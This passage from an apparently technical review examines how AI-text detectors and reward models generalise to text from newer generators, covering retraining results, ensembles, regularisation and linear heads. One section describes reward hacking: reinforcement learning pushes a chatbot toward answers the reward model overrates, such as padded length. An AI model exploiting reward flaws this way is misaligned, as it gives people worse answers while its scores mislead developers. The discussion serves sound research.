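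|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, LaTeX source | 82.4 | 39.5 → 78.9 | 42.9 → 68.4 |
| Prose, LaTeX source | 90.7 | 46.5 → 53.0 | 41.5 → 42.0 |
| Proofs, text from PDF | 75.2 | 27.4 → 64.5 | 39.1 → 61.5 |
| Prose, text from PDF | 86.2 | 40.5 → 54.7 | 42.2 → 46.9 |

Retraining with the new passages recovered most of the loss on proofs but little of it on prose. Scores on GPT-6 Astra's text improved more in every row, even though it supplied fewer of the new passages, so the number of samples wasn't the only factor. Each test set had about 100 machine-written passages, so any single figure is uncertain by up to 10 percentage points either way. Huang and colleagues also retrained only once.

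Nakajima and Mizuno also found that more data isn't always enough. They trained one detector on a mixture of all 23 versions, with about 138 rewrites from each. It missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, down from more than half before they added Muse-Glimmer to the mixture. When they used all the available rewrites, over 3,000 per version, the detector still missed 37.9%. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed only 2.6%.

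Running 23 separate detectors and flagging an abstract if any of them fired reduced the misses to 1.4% but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. With a stricter threshold shared by all 23, the combination flagged 1.1% of human abstracts and missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. This was better than the single mixed detector, though it takes 23 times as much computation.

A detector can also adapt to unlabelled text. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers on known human texts and a batch of newly submitted, unlabelled ones. In theory, the best such classifier labels all the known human texts as human and as few of the new ones as possible. They report that this approach still worked on generators missing from the original training data. It needs a large enough batch and human examples that resemble current human writing, and such examples are getting harder to verify. *DeTeCtive* (2024)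 describes a simpler update, in which the developer encodes samples from the new generator and adds them to a database of reference examples without retraining.

### Reward models scoring a newer model's answers

A reward model faces a similar problem when developers use it to train a chatbot, because the chatbot's answers change during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the answers it was trained on and on the updated chatbot's answers. Answer length, for example, can mislead the reward model. Suppose the training answers all had 100 to 300 words, people preferred the fuller ones, and the reward model's head learned to add 0.5 points per 100 words. A newer model's 900-word answer then scores 3 points more than an equally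 good 300-word answer, so the reward model gives it a 95% chance of being preferred.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse than an ordinary change of generator does, because it trains the chatbot to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers that don't deserve their high scores. A newer model from another company may write in ways the reward model hasn't been trained on, but nobody has trained it to score highly on this reward model.

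There seems to be no equivalent of Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment for reward models. Such an experiment would measure how often an old reward model agrees with people about a newer model's answers, and how much fresh preference data improves the agreement. The closest evidence comes from *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which retrained the reward model repeatedly on the original labels as the chatbot changed. The method gives more weight to answers that the updated chatbot is more likely to write than the original one was. The resulting chatbots and summarisation models were significantly better than those trained with baseline methods.

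But reweighting can't supply preferences about kinds of answers that the original model never wrote. New comparisons could supply them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes newer workflows that retrain the reward model regularly instead of training it once at the start.

Developers have also tried to make reward models more robust through regularisation. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the reward head and trains both on the same hidden states. The added text-generation loss helps the hidden states retain general information about language. This would not help a probe, because training a probe does not change the hidden states.

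*reWordBench* (2025) regularises the scores instead, so that paraphrases of the same answer get similar rewards. This reduced the loss of accuracy on reworded inputs and several other kinds of altered input. Some penalties do not help. *BaseReward* (2025), which trained a reward model for text and images, tested score centring and a correction for answer length but left both out of its default design. None of these tests isolates the effect of using a newer model to generate the text.

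### How much the linear head contributes

Most of the detectors' failures come from the training data and would affect other classifiers too. RoBERTa detectors trained on text from the new versions caught nearly all the rewrites, so the design can detect them. Nakajima and Mizuno repeated their experiment with a detector that uses only word frequencies and no neural network. When trained on text from earlier versions, it caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, less than the RoBERTa detectors trained on earlier versions. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) also found that classifiers based on text features had widely varying miss rates on text from generators released after their training data.

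Asking a large language model directly may be more robust than using a trained head. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the accuracy of models asked directly was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories that appeared after their training cutoffs. However, the texts and thresholds differ too much from Nakajima and Mizuno's to tell which approach is more robust.

A linear head can be the better choice for reward models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares reward models with a linear head to ones that calculate the reward from the language model's token probabilities. The models without the head relied more on superficial wording and often generalised worse, both on familiar data and when the wording changed.

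Training the RoBERTa and Qwen detectors described here changed at least part of the backbone, so their results are only indirect evidence about probes. A probe's linear head would be the problem if it could separate human text from each generator's text individually but not from all of them together. A developer can check this by training one head on human text and the new generator's text, and another on the combined data from all generators. If only the first head works on the new text, a single linear boundary may not be enough, and a second head or a nonlinear classifier could help.
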